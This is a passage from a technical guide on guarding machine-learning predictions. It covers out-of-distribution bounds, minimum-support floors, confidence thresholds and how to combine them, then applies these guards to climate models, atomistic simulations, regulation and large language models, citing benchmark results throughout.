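| Spread within the ensemble | 85% | 3.45 | 8 of 10 |
| Angle to the five nearest compounds | 81% | 6.10 | 5 of 10 |
| Average distance to the five nearest | 79% | 6.50 | 4 of 10 |

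The differences are larger than they look because the predicted class alone already separates most positives from negatives. Even a random measure of certainty would have an AUROC of 80% on the mutation data, so the distance scores were close to useless there. By contrast, rejecting the 20% of compounds with the least certain class probabilities largely avoided regions where the error rate exceeded 30%.

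Klingspohn and colleagues attribute the result to where isolated compounds lie. Some are near the boundary between classes, which is poorly placed there because data are scarce. Others are far from the boundary on the correct side and are easy to classify. A distance score flags both kinds because it ignores the class labels. The researchers add that distances are hard to measure with so many descriptors, which in this study were often 166 counts of chemical substructures.

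The experiment's design also favoured confidence. For most of the data sets, the researchers divided the compounds at random into training and test sets, so both came from the same process. The result shows which score finds errors among familiar compounds, but gives little evidence about compounds from a new chemical family, a case that matters for a guard. Confidence is also useful only when the model is reasonably good. On liver toxicity data, where the classifiers did badly, none of the scores helped much.

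### Newer benchmarks

Hofman and colleagues' benchmark, published in November 2026, covers 23 methods. To measure abstention, they withheld a growing share of test images, starting with the most uncertain, and averaged the accuracy on the rest. They measured OOD detection with AUROC, using foreign images that resemble the training classes ("near") and ones that don't ("far"). This is how some of the methods did:

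| Method | Abstention, ImageNet | Near, ImageNet | Far, ImageNet | Near, CIFAR-10 | Far, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 92.7% | 77.7% | 77.9% | 87.2% | 91.2% |
| Deep ensemble | 93.5% | 78.3% | 82.0% | 90.1% | 92.8% |
| DDU | 92.8% | 68.1% | 79.8% | 89.9% | 93.5% |
| SNGP | 89.2% | 75.2% | 76.7% | 84.7% | 88.4% |
| Posterior network | 87.9% | 54.7% | 56.4% | 83.7% | 88.7% |

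A single network's own confidence is hard to improve on for abstention. The ensemble of ten networks did better by less than a point on ImageNet, and part of that gain may come from its more accurate predictions. Its advantage was larger for detecting images far from the training distribution.

DDU, which measures density in feature space, beat the single network on both near and far foreign images on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet it was slightly better for far images but almost ten points worse for near ones, which fits Li and colleagues' account of overlapping and irrelevant features. The benchmark used DDU's softmax entropy for the abstention task, so its score of 92.8% there is not evidence for density. SNGP and the posterior network build distance or support into the model itself, so in theory their uncertainty should track it, but on real images both did worse than an ordinary network on every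 measure here.

Recalibration also affected the two tasks differently. Temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one constant before the softmax, raised the far AUROC on ImageNet from 77.9% to 80.3% but lowered the abstention score from 92.7% to 91.4%. (With more than two classes, this can change which of two inputs has the higher top-class probability.)

Hofman and colleagues also tested whether epistemic uncertainty identifies the examples most worth labelling, as it should if it measures a lack of data. On two tabular data sets, no method beat choosing the examples whose two most likely classes were closest in probability, and total uncertainty worked better than the epistemic part alone. They suggest that the problem may be how epistemic uncertainty is currently estimated, rather than the idea of using it this way. For now, builders who want to know where data are thin have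 good reason to count examples as well.

Testing uncertainty scores only on abstention can hide large differences in how well they detect out-of-distribution inputs. In *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated six epistemic scores from the same sets of predictions. On CIFAR-10, the average abstention results ranged only from 97.6% to 98.2%. For separating CIFAR-10 from house numbers, the AUROC ranged from 76.6% for mutual information to 83.0% for a score that uses the range of probabilities given to each class. Wang and colleagues explain that different scores can reject much the same images, and that there is little left to gain when the model is already accurate. The computation needed for the best score doubles with each additional class.

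### Better at detecting a shift, worse at abstaining

A study of fetal ultrasound shows the two tasks diverging within one application. A hospital system might use a classifier to recognise whether an image shows the fetus's abdomen, brain, femur or thorax. In *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*, Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025) asked whether the uncertainty score has to come from that classifier. They trained other classifiers on the same images to predict the scanner model, the image format or the mother's body-mass group. They used eight uncertainty methods and five random seeds for each of the four tasks, which gave 160 models.

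They tested two kinds of shift. In one, images of the same four body parts came from another site or from less advanced scanners in African clinics. The body-part classifiers were less accurate on the other site's images and even less accurate on the African ones. With almost every uncertainty method, the scanner classifiers detected this shift best. In the other kind, the images showed different anatomy. The body-part classifiers detected this shift best by far when the images came from the original source. When the images came from the other site, the scanner classifiers did slightly better, perhaps because some of these images came from different ultrasound probes.

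Wong and colleagues then used each uncertainty score to decide when the body-part classifier should abstain on images from other scanners. The ranking reversed, with scores from the body-part classifiers generally giving higher accuracy on the accepted images than scores from the scanner classifiers.

This makes sense because detecting an unfamiliar scanner and recognising a hard image are different tasks. An unfamiliar scanner changes an image's texture and noise, which a scanner classifier must detect, but a clear picture of a femur may still be easy to recognise. An ambiguous picture may be hard to classify even if it comes from a familiar scanner and looks normal to the scanner classifier. The study covers only classifier-based methods, so it doesn't compare confidence with every kind of distance score. But it shows that a high AUROC for detecting a shift is not evidence that a guard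 will withhold incorrect answers.

Wong and colleagues recommend choosing the score according to how it will be used. A system that monitors incoming images and signals when the model needs retraining should use the score that best detects shift. A system that sends doubtful cases to a clinician should use the score that leaves the fewest errors among the cases it does not send.

### Which guard answers which question

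| Question | Guard | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Does this input lie outside the conditions the model was built for? | OOD bound | Misses foreign inputs with familiar features |
| Is there enough relevant data behind this estimate? | Support floor | Ignores whether the model fits those data well |
| Is the model likely to choose the wrong answer among those it knows? | Chow's rule with a calibrated probability | Accepts confident errors on unfamiliar inputs |

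If inputs rarely change and the main aim is to reduce errors, the model's top-class probability is a sensible starting point, and a distance score is worth adding only if tests show an improvement. If a new scanner, a broken sensor or an unknown kind of object could cause serious harm, confidence alone is not an adequate guard, however well it performs on familiar test data. The minimum-support threshold is useful in both settings because a model can be confident in an estimate based on a single example, and neither confidence nor distance measures how many examples support an estimate.

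An ensemble's epistemic score responds to distance from the training data and to thin data in some models, but hardly at all in others, so a builder should test it on each question before replacing a guard with it. DDU uses separate measures by design: feature density for unfamiliarity and softmax entropy for ambiguity. A system that uses both still needs a rule for inputs where they disagree.

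## Combining the guards and acting when one fires

The OOD bound, the support floor and the confidence threshold catch different inputs, so a system may need all three. The builder must also decide how to combine them and what to do with the inputs they stop.

### The order of the checks

1. Check that the input is valid: the required fields are present, in the right units and physically possible.
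2. Apply the OOD bound.
3. Apply the support floor.
4. Apply the uncertainty threshold to whatever remains.

The order of the checks matters because each check relies on the ones before it. With fixed thresholds, the order doesn't change which estimates the system withholds, because an input has to pass every check.

An OOD score is reliable only if each input means the same thing as it did in training. If a clinic starts sending temperatures in Fahrenheit, the OOD bound will probably flag them, but someone reading the log will see what look like unusual patients rather than a wrong unit. Missing values are harder to catch because many systems replace them with the training average, which can make a half-empty record look more typical than a complete one. The validity check therefore has to run before the system fills in missing values.

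A support count is meaningful only if the input belongs with the examples being counted. The OOD bound should therefore be applied first, so that a case like the patient with extreme blood potassium isn't treated as well supported just because her group is large.

The uncertainty threshold relies on the model's probabilities being accurate for the inputs that reach it, so the builder should calibrate those probabilities only on cases that pass the earlier checks. Suppose the model gives a probability of 95% to each of 1,000 calibration cases, and 900 of them pass. The model is right on 96% of those 900 but only 60% of the other 100, or 92.4% overall. Calibrating on all 1,000 would therefore make the model look overconfident, and the threshold would withhold good estimates.

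The thresholds also have to be compatible. In the toy set, an input needs three examples within 0.5 to pass the floor, so only inputs between −1.5 and 0.1 pass. The logistic model's confidence never exceeds 86% in that range, but Chow's rule with c = 0.05 requires 95%. The three checks together would therefore withhold the estimate for every input, although each threshold looked reasonable alone.

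The system should record why it withheld an estimate, because the remedy depends on the reason. Ideally, it also logs every score, the thresholds, the model version and the fallback used. If it logs only the first failed check, loosening the OOD bound will seem to cause more support failures, when the same inputs are just failing one step later.

### How false alarms add up

Suppose two checks each flag 5% of in-distribution inputs. Together they flag 5% if they always flag the same inputs and 10% if they never overlap. If they are independent, the total is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. A third independent check at 5% raises the total to 14.3%.

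Real checks usually overlap somewhat. *CORE* (2026) combines a network's confidence with a score from the part of its features that doesn't contribute to the predicted class. It describes the two scores' failures as approximately independent, but reports a correlation of 0.30 to 0.40. If two checks each flagged 5% of good inputs and their flags had a correlation of 0.35, together they would flag 8.1% of good inputs.

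The simplest way to keep the total false-alarm rate at 5% is to allow each of two checks 2.5%. This works however much the checks overlap, but it is stricter than necessary if they often flag the same inputs. To avoid this, the builder can put the scores on a common scale, keep only the worst one for each calibration case, and set a single conformal bound on these worst scores. The builder has to fix the scale before looking at the calibration cases.

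Adding a check can also lower the miss rate, since an OOD input is now missed only if both checks miss it. If one check misses 40% of OOD inputs and the other 50%, together they miss 20% if their misses are independent, but possibly 40% if they miss the same inputs. Two distance scores computed from the same collapsed features are likely to miss the same inputs, so the second would add false alarms but catch few additional OOD inputs.

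### The optimal merged rule

With separate checks, an input that is slightly unusual and slightly uncertain passes both. A merged score can add the two risks. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derived the best possible rule for a classifier that receives both familiar and OOD inputs:

withhold if (1 − c_in − c_out)(1 − p) + c_out · r > c_in

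Here p is the true probability that the model's best answer is right, assuming a familiar input, and r is the density ratio from Bayes' rule, P(x | OOD) / P(x | familiar). The penalty is c_in for withholding the estimate on a familiar input, c_out for using it on an OOD input, and 1 − c_in − c_out for an error on a familiar input. Setting c_out to zero gives Chow's rule. If c_in + c_out = 1, errors on familiar inputs carry no penalty and the decision depends only on r.

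The costs have to reflect how common OOD inputs are. In the earlier example, a wrong reading of a scan cost £200 and a review £10. Suppose 1% of scans are OOD and using the estimate on one costs £1,000, or £990 more than reviewing it. The three costs, weighted by frequency, are then:

- error on a familiar scan: 0.99 × £200 = £198
- review of a familiar scan: 0.99 × £10 = £9.90
- estimate used on an OOD scan: 0.01 × £990 = £9.90

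Dividing by £198 turns the rule into

withhold if (1 − p) + 0.05r > 0.05

Separate checks with the same limits would require p to be at least 95% and r to be at most 1.

| p | r | Merged score | Merged rule | Separate checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 0.2 | 0.040 | use | use |
| 97% | 0.5 | 0.055 | withhold | use |
| 99.9% | 2 | 0.101 | withhold | withhold |

In the second row, using the estimate has an expected cost of about £11, so the £10 review is the better choice.

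Few builders know what share of their inputs will be OOD. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, avoid the need for it by having the builder choose the smallest acceptable share t of familiar inputs to answer and a relative cost α, between 0 and 1, for accepting OOD inputs. For α below 1, the best score is then

(1 − p) + r · αt / (1 − α)

and the builder sets its threshold on familiar data so that a share t passes.

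### Estimating the density ratio

Both rules need r, which depends on the OOD inputs. Franc and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no method can reliably learn the best rule from in-distribution data alone. This extends the result of Fang and colleagues on OOD detection.

One way round this is to log unlabelled inputs after deployment. A second classifier learns to distinguish them from the training data, which gives the ratio of the two densities, R. If a share π of the logged inputs are OOD, then

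r = (R − (1 − π)) / π

With π = 10%, an input three times as common in the log as in the training data has r = (3 − 0.9)/0.1 = 21. Franc and colleagues estimate π from the same data, which is possible only if no fraction of the OOD inputs is distributed like the familiar ones.

A test of this method on ImageNet used five sets of foreign images and averaged the combined risk over all acceptance levels. Using the top-class probability alone gave an average risk between 9.4% and 17.5%, depending on the set. Adding the learned ratio reduced it to between 4.2% and 7.4%. But half the unlabelled images were foreign, and they came from the same collections as the test images. The improvement is likely to be smaller when a deployed model meets foreign inputs unlike those in its unlabelled data.

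The other option is to use an ordinary OOD score in place of r. Franc and colleagues tried this with the scores they compared. On the hardest set, the best simple sum had a risk of 17.4%, almost the same as confidence alone, so most of the gain on that set came from the estimate of r.

Narasimhan and colleagues also found that the result depends on the OOD score. They counted accepting a foreign image as three times as bad as an error and tested on equal numbers of familiar and foreign images. With ImageNet as the training set and a score based on the part of the features outside their main directions of variation, their rule beat the top-class probability on five of eight foreign sets and did worse on the other three. On photographs of faces, it lowered the average risk from 0.241 to 0.145. With a score based on the size of the features, it did worse than the top-class probability on all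 eight sets.

### Whether to merge

*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) tested two separate thresholds, one on confidence and one on an OOD score. It used an F1 score that rewards accepting correctly classified familiar images and rejecting everything else. With CIFAR-100 as the training set, adding the best of about a dozen OOD scores to confidence raised F1 from 57.0% to 59.2% when the unfamiliar images were very different from the training images, but only from 67.4% to 67.7% when they were similar. Narasimhan and colleagues' merged rule did about as well as confidence alone.

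These figures use the best thresholds for the test images, which favours two thresholds, since the second can always be set so that it never fires. A further experiment was more realistic. Li, Sha and colleagues chose thresholds using CIFAR-10 as the foreign set and then tested on handwritten digits:

| Check | F1, thresholds chosen on CIFAR-10 | F1, best thresholds for the digits |
|---|---|---|
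| Confidence only | 24.4% | 27.2% |
| OOD score only | 24.9% | 30.3% |
| Both | 26.0% | 31.9% |

Using both checks improved results by one or two points, while choosing the thresholds on the wrong OOD images lowered them by nearly six. Finding representative OOD examples is therefore worth more effort than refining how the scores are combined.

Some merged scores also don't behave as described. *CORE* standardises its two scores, adds them, and describes the sum as flagging an input if either score is abnormal. But in a sum, one score can offset the other. If low scores are suspicious and the threshold is −2, an input scoring −3 and +1.5 totals −1.5 and passes, though a separate check on each score at −2 would have stopped it. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) uses a different method, which doesn't require the builder to distinguish between types of shift before combining scores.

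Separate checks are the better default because they need no estimate of r and show which problem occurred. A merged score is worth trying when the builder has logged many deployment inputs, or when reviewers can handle only a limited number of cases and the system has to rank them. Even then, the validity check and support floor should stay separate, because the optimal rule treats p as known, which isn't justified when p was learned from a single example.

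### Choosing a fallback

Withholding an estimate helps only if whatever replaces it is better for that input. Ruggieri and Pugnana describe two common replacements, another model and a human expert. For a human expert, their formula adds the model's expected loss on the cases it handles to the expert's expected loss on the rest. The expert's loss can be positive even when the answer is correct, because it can include the cost of consulting the expert.

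This changes the threshold in Chow's rule. If a review costs £10 and the reviewer is still wrong 4% of the time, at £200 per error, withholding an answer costs £18 on average. That raises c from 0.05 to 0.09, so the system should answer when its answer is at least 91% likely to be correct.

The reviewer's error rate has to be measured on the cases the system withholds, which may be unusually hard. If the system withholds 100 cases, the model might have got 12% of them wrong, while a reviewer who errs on 5% of ordinary cases gets 15% of them wrong. The guard has added three errors and 100 reviews, but a test that counts only the errors among accepted estimates would still show an improvement. Reviewers often do better than the model because they can use information it lacks, such as a further medical test, so showing them only the model's inputs loses much of the benefit of review.

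The right fallback also depends on why the system withheld the estimate:

| Recorded reason | Immediate fallback | Longer-term remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid input | Ask for the value again | Repair the sensor or form |
| Beyond the OOD bound | A person, or an established rule | Decide whether the model should cover such cases |
| Too little support | A broader group's estimate, with a wider interval | Collect more cases of this kind |
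| Too uncertain | A person with additional information | Add a measurement that separates the possible answers |

When few observations support an estimate, a wider interval is suitable because the number of observations indicates how wide it should be. Widening the interval is less suitable beyond the OOD bound, where Schultz and colleagues found that error bars could be wrong. A simpler model is not automatically safe there, since it also extrapolates. An established rule is safer if people have already used it in those conditions. The same reasoning supports copying the existing policy where data are thin.

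Giving no answer is easy to implement, but it leaves the user to decide what to do without an estimate. This is acceptable in a search tool but not in a controller that has to set a valve every second.

Human reviewers can handle only a limited number of cases. If a system receives 10,000 inputs a day and its checks flag 9.75% of them, reviewing the 975 flagged cases at five minutes each takes 81 hours a day, or about ten full-time people. Reviewers who see mostly false alarms may also start approving cases without looking closely. The load is least predictable when the guard matters most. If a new scanner pushes the flagged share to 40%, for example, the same team receives 4,000 cases. The builder should decide in advance what happens to cases the team can't review, because otherwise someone under pressure is likely to switch the guard off.

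### Corrections in a climate model

In some systems, each estimate affects the next input. Sanford, Clark and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the predictions of ML-corrected climate models with novelty detection*, worked with a climate model whose grid cells are about 200 km wide. It is cheap to run but misses small processes such as thunderstorms. A neural network, trained on a simulation with 3 km cells, corrects each vertical column of the atmosphere as the model runs:

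rate of change = physics + η × learned correction

The guard, η, is 1 if the column looks like the training data and 0 otherwise. When η is 0, the fallback is the original physics, which is less accurate but stable.

In *Machine-learned climate model corrections from a global storm-resolving model* (2022), the researchers needed a guard because correcting the winds as well as temperature and humidity produced temperature errors that grew quickly within a week and eventually made the model unstable. Each bad correction pushed the simulated atmosphere further from the training data, which made the next correction worse.

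Sanford and colleagues compared two guards. One was a range box on the temperatures at 79 levels. The other was a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which scores a column by its weighted similarity to selected training columns:

score(x) = Σ αᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²)

They set the bound at the lowest score of any training column, so the guard flagged none of the training data. They then simulated a year with each set-up and measured the error against the fine-grid simulation:

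| Learned correction | Guard | Columns left to physics | Temperature error (K) | Rainfall error (mm/day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 100% | 2.09 | 1.78 |
| Temperature, humidity | None | 0% | 1.86 | 1.43 |
| Temperature, humidity | SVM on temperature | 2.5% | 1.97 | 1.49 |
| Winds too | None | 0% | 2.43 | 3.39 |
| Winds too | Range box | 35.7% | 5.15 | 3.57 |
| Winds too | SVM on temperature | 40.0% | 1.58 | 1.40 |
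| Winds too | SVM on temperature and humidity | 50.7% | 1.53 | 1.24 |

The unguarded simulation with wind corrections crashed after 38 days, so its errors were measured only over that period. With the better SVM as the guard, the same corrections gave the most accurate simulation, even though the guard switched them off about half the time.

The range box prevented the crash, but the year's temperatures were far less accurate than with physics alone. It reacted only after the tropics had become hotter than anything in the training data, so it stopped the error from growing but didn't remove it. The SVM flagged the drift earlier and prevented it. In a feedback loop, a guard therefore has to act while the fallback can still correct the error.

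In the third row, the guard was unnecessary because the correction without winds was already stable. Switching the correction off in 2.5% of columns made the simulation slightly less accurate.

Sanford and colleagues also tried other bounds and found the lowest errors when the guard flagged between 40% and 60% of columns, a rate that would seem far too high to a builder judging the guard by its false alarms. Fading the correction out instead of switching it off removed sharp jumps between neighbouring columns but made little difference to accuracy. The comparison uses one simulated year per set-up, so small differences between set-ups may not be reliable. A builder also needs a fine-grid reference to choose the bound this way.

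### Two thresholds in simulations of atoms

Machine-learned interatomic potentials, the models of atomic forces that Zeni and colleagues studied, have the same feedback problem. A simulation moves the atoms a tiny distance, recalculates the forces and repeats, so a wrong force leads to an arrangement that the training data covers even less well. A quantum-mechanical calculation of the forces is a very good fallback, but it is far too slow to run at every step, so these systems often use it to produce new training data instead.

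Podryabinkin and Shapeev (2017) developed a widely used score for this, the extrapolation grade. For a model with m adjustable coefficients, it selects the m training examples whose features span the largest volume. It then writes the features of a new arrangement as a weighted sum of theirs:

b(x) = c₁b(x₁) + … + c_m b(x_m)

The grade is the largest absolute weight. It is at most 1 for every training example, and a value above 1 means extrapolation.

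A straight line has two coefficients, so the selected examples in the toy set are the two extremes, −1.5 and 1.4. Query C, at 3.0, equals −0.55 × (−1.5) + 1.55 × 1.4, which gives it a grade of 1.55. Query B has a grade of 0.97. Like leverage, the grade does not show whether there are examples near the query.

Typical thresholds are about 2 and 10:

- Below 2, the simulation continues normally.
- Between 2 and 10, it continues but saves the arrangement for possible labelling.
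- Above 10, it stops.

The researcher then runs the quantum calculation on a selection of the saved arrangements, retrains the model and restarts the simulation. The lower threshold lets one run collect many useful examples. The upper threshold stops the run before unreliable forces produce physically impossible arrangements, which would make poor training data.

A false-alarm rate that is tolerable for single predictions would be too high here. If a guard checks each of 1,000 atoms and wrongly flags 0.1% of them independently, each step has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. This is another reason to collect data when values are moderate and stop only when they are extreme.

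### What official documents require

Regulators have adopted the general idea of these guards but mostly leave the method and threshold to the model's builder. In 2004, the member countries of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies, agreed on five principles for validating models that predict a chemical's properties from its structure. The third is that a model should have "a defined domain of applicability", with no particular score prescribed. The OECD's 2023 assessment framework also covers individual predictions. An assessor checks that the input is correct, that the substance lies within the model's domain and that the prediction is reliable, in roughly the same order as the checks above. The assessor also considers whether the result suits the regulatory purpose.

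Annex 22, a proposed addition to the European Union's guidelines for manufacturing medicines, deals with AI. Under the draft, a model that classifies or predicts should, where applicable, have a threshold so that it gives results only when suitable. If its confidence is very low, the manufacturer should consider having it return "undecided". The draft also calls for logging confidence scores during testing and monitoring whether inputs still fall within the model's intended range. It sets no general numerical limit for confidence or for distance from that range.

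Annex 22 is not yet in force. NSF's *Revised EU- PIC/S GMP on Documentation, Computer Systems and AI* (2025) reports that the draft was published on 7 July 2025, with comments due by 7 October 2025. The draft would exclude probabilistic models, including large language models, from critical manufacturing uses. GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that the European Medicines Agency is reassessing that exclusion and scheduled a workshop on the annex for 30 June and 1 July 2026. According to Scilife, a software vendor, the agency's inspectors aim to send a final text to the European Commission in the last quarter of 2026, but no adoption date is confirmed.

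Under the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning, applicants define an operational design domain, meaning the conditions under which the model is supposed to work. The system should monitor whether its inputs stay within that domain, in both range and distribution, and indicate when they don't. A range box alone would check only the range. The concept paper is guidance, not binding law, and in November 2025 the agency opened a consultation on more formal specifications.

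## Applying the guards to large language models

A large language model is trained to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of documents. Most developers don't disclose that collection, so someone building on the model can't measure an input's distance from it or count the examples in it. One model also serves many tasks, from translation to tax advice, so it has no single range of intended inputs. The wording of its output rarely shows whether a claim is correct, since an invented date of birth reads as smoothly as a real one.

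The substitutes for distance and support depend on where the guard sits:

| Place of the guard | Substitute for distance | Substitute for support |
|---|---|---|
| A general model | Embedding distance to a calibration set | How often the fact appears in training text |
| A system that answers from retrieved documents | How closely the passages match the question | Number of independent passages that agree |
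| A classifier or judge fine-tuned on known data | Embedding distance to the fine-tuning examples | Number of graded examples of the same question type |

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, usually taken from one of the model's hidden layers.

For a general model, distance to a calibration set shows whether a question is unusual for the application, not whether it is unusual for the model. If a customer asks a bank's assistant for a poem about autumn, the request is far from the bank's past questions, but the training text probably contained thousands of such poems. A question about the fee on a discontinued account is close to the past questions, but the answer may not be in the training text.

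### How often a fact appears in training text

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) measured support for individual facts by counting the training documents that mention the same people, places or things as a question and its answer. For a question about a poet's birthplace, it would count the documents that name both the poet and the town. Accuracy rose with the count across several question sets, training collections and model sizes, and the paper found evidence that the relationship was causal. It estimated that the models of 2022 would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with little support in the training text.

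This count is hard to use as a support floor because it requires access to the training text and includes documents that name both the poet and the town without saying that the poet was born there. A builder without that access can use a public measure of how well known the subject is, but only as a rough guide.

### When every sampled answer is the same wrong answer

Many builders therefore rely on the model's output. To compute one common score, semantic entropy, they ask the model the same question several times with some randomness, group the answers by meaning, and calculate the entropy of the group sizes. If six of ten answers name one drug, three name another and one names a third, the entropy is 1.3 bits. If all ten agree, the entropy is zero, whether or not the answers are right.

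*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) tested this entropy score on four small open models, with 1,000 questions from each of three sets: general knowledge (TriviaQA), biomedical research (BioASQ) and medical exams (MedicalQA). With Qwen3 4B on TriviaQA, many questions had an entropy of about zero. The model answered some of these correctly and others wrongly, so no entropy threshold can separate them.

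They proposed adding a correctness probe, a logistic regression that reads the model's hidden layer just before it starts to answer and predicts whether the answer will be right. A second logistic regression combines the probe's prediction with the entropy. These are the AUROCs for detecting wrong answers on TriviaQA:

| Model | Semantic entropy | Probe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 88.4% | 81.3% | 86.3% |
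| Qwen3 4B | 84.4% | 88.8% | 91.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 75.2% | 75.2% | 78.5% |
| Ministral 8B | 82.3% | 75.0% | 79.6% |

Phillips and colleagues conclude that the combination generally helps, but their full results are more mixed. It beat semantic entropy alone in only five of the 12 pairings of model and question set, all with Qwen or Gemma. It helped more with a score that takes less computation, the average likelihood of the words in a single answer, and beat that score in ten of the 12 pairings. Each test set had only 150 questions, so the small differences are unreliable.

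They also set thresholds for target error rates between 5% and 30% and measured how far the actual error rate was from the target. For Ministral on BioASQ, adding the probe reduced the average gap from 18.7 to 7.0 percentage points with the score that takes less compute, but only from 7.1 to 6.1 with semantic entropy. On MedicalQA, where the models answered at most about a quarter of the questions correctly, most methods had error rates far from the target.

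The probe is worth trying if a builder has several hundred graded answers and sampling ten answers to every question is impractical. These tests cover short factual answers from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, so models that are much larger may fail differently.

### Asking the model to apply the threshold

A builder could also state the threshold in the prompt and let the model decide when to abstain. In a scoring rule proposed by Kalai and colleagues, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer earns 0, and an abstention earns t, so under Chow's rule the model should answer only if its probability of being right is above t. As t rises, a model that follows the rule should not answer more questions.

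Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models on short factual questions. The prompt stated the rule, either alone or with an extra line that told the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain". The average abstention rates were:

| Stated threshold | Rule alone | With the extra line |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 4% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 24% | 93% |
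| 0.75 | 20% | 91% |
| 0.9 | 19% | 92% |

The extra line changed the abstention rate greatly, but the threshold hardly changed it. Without the line, a stricter threshold led to slightly fewer abstentions. Reporting only the 91% abstention rate would make the model look cautious, even though it would abstain about as often when told that a 50% chance of being right was enough.

To test whether the models ignored the threshold because they had no usable estimate of their own accuracy, Moon gave them the probability that a candidate answer was correct and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. The 12 versions averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31, but their abstention on ordinary questions still rose by only about three points as the threshold went from 0.5 to 0.9.

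Moon then trained one of the models, OLMo 3 7B, to abstain according to the stated threshold, using examples with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The trained model answered 31% of questions at 0.5, but only 17% at the more lenient threshold of 0.3, which it had not trained on. At 0.75 it answered 1%, but when Moon added the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words." before the question, it answered between 93% and 94%. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, as it should, but the same sentence again raised the share it answered to 93%.

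Users often include instructions about length, which have nothing to do with whether an answer is right, so a builder who relies on trained abstention has to test it with many phrasings. The training worked better on another model, Qwen2.5-7B, which did better than always abstaining at a threshold of 0.75, which it had not trained on. Moon's results come from open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested did abstain more as the threshold rose, but at 0.75 and 0.9 they still scored below a policy of always abstaining.

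### Keeping the threshold outside the model

Moon also tested a threshold that the surrounding system applies. The system asks the model in a fresh conversation whether its answer is correct, reads the probability it assigns to "yes", recalibrates that probability using graded questions, and uses the answer only if the result is above t. Raising t therefore can't increase coverage, whatever the wording of the prompt.

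The guard's performance still depends on the number of graded questions. To compare policies at t = 0.75, Moon gave 1 point for a correct answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With no recalibration, OLMo 3 averaged −0.89 points per question, far below the 0 it would have scored by never answering. It averaged −0.04 with 100 graded questions, 0.02 with 200 and 0.04 with all 2,540. So 100 graded questions were too few to beat never answering, and the next 100 brought most of the remaining gain.

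The graded questions also have to resemble the ones the system will receive. When Moon recalibrated on TriviaQA and applied the threshold to PopQA, another set of factual questions, the system answered 29% of them at 0.75 and did worse than always abstaining. When Moon recalibrated on PopQA and applied the threshold to TriviaQA, the system was too cautious but did not do worse than always abstaining. A plausible reason is that Moon drew the PopQA questions evenly from ten bands of popularity, so many of them concern obscure subjects with little support in the training text. A builder whose users ask about both famous and obscure subjects should check the threshold separately for each.

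### Systems that answer from retrieved documents

Some systems search a document collection and give the model the passages they find. This makes the answer less dependent on the training text, and *Long-Tail Knowledge* found that it helped with rarely mentioned facts. The system can also record which passages support each answer, so the builder can inspect them.

The closest equivalent of an OOD bound is a minimum similarity between the question and the best-matching passage. If nothing in the collection is close, the system has no evidence to answer from. But a close passage may not contain the answer. A page on last year's tax rates matches a question about this year's almost perfectly, so the system should check the date separately, before it applies the bound.

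A support floor can require several independent passages that agree. Suppose a search returns ten passages, nine giving one answer and one giving another. If eight of the nine are copies of a single press release, there are only three sources, split two to one. Counting all ten as separate evidence is the same mistake as counting duplicate patient records. Even independent sources can share an error, so agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of checked answers.

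Retrieval can also serve as the first fallback. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether another model's factual answer is correct. The system retrieves documents only if the judge is uncertain, which avoids searches on easy cases. If the judge is still uncertain after seeing the documents, a person reviews the case. The method sets both uncertainty thresholds together on graded cases, using the same Clopper–Pearson bounds that the US health statisticians use for proportions.

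### Does confidence fall when the evidence gets worse?

A confidence threshold set on complete evidence may not work when some of the evidence is missing. Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, tested this with video, where it is easy to remove evidence by showing the model fewer frames. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, answered 300 multiple-choice questions about short clips and stated its confidence in each answer. Ortiz first gave it up to 18 frames per clip, then only six:

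| | Up to 18 frames | 6 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate with no threshold | 23.6% | 27.4% |
| Median stated confidence | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Coverage at a threshold of 0.71 | 63.7% | 53.7% |
| Error rate at a threshold of 0.71 | 9.4% | 9.3% |

When the number of frames fell by two-thirds, the threshold worked as intended, because the system answered fewer questions and kept the same error rate. Ortiz concludes that the model's confidence does not reflect a lack of evidence, because it fell by only about 3% on average. But confidence should not fall in proportion to the number of frames, since six frames are often enough, and error without a threshold rose by only about four percentage points. Ortiz's example of an overconfident mistake is a wrong answer about how one dog was holding another down. The model's stated confidence was 0.70, so a threshold of 0.71 would have withheld that answer.

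A second measurement supports Ortiz's concern better. Ortiz read the probability that the model assigned to its chosen option instead of asking the model to state its confidence. When the model saw only the first half of each clip, accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, but the average probability fell only from 0.871 to 0.861. The model's overconfidence grew by about four percentage points, and a threshold on this probability would not have corrected for the missing half.

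The system can check how many frames or passages it supplied and which part of the video they cover, and withhold the answer when too much is missing. It doesn't have to rely on the model's confidence to detect the problem.

### Fine-tuned classifiers and judges

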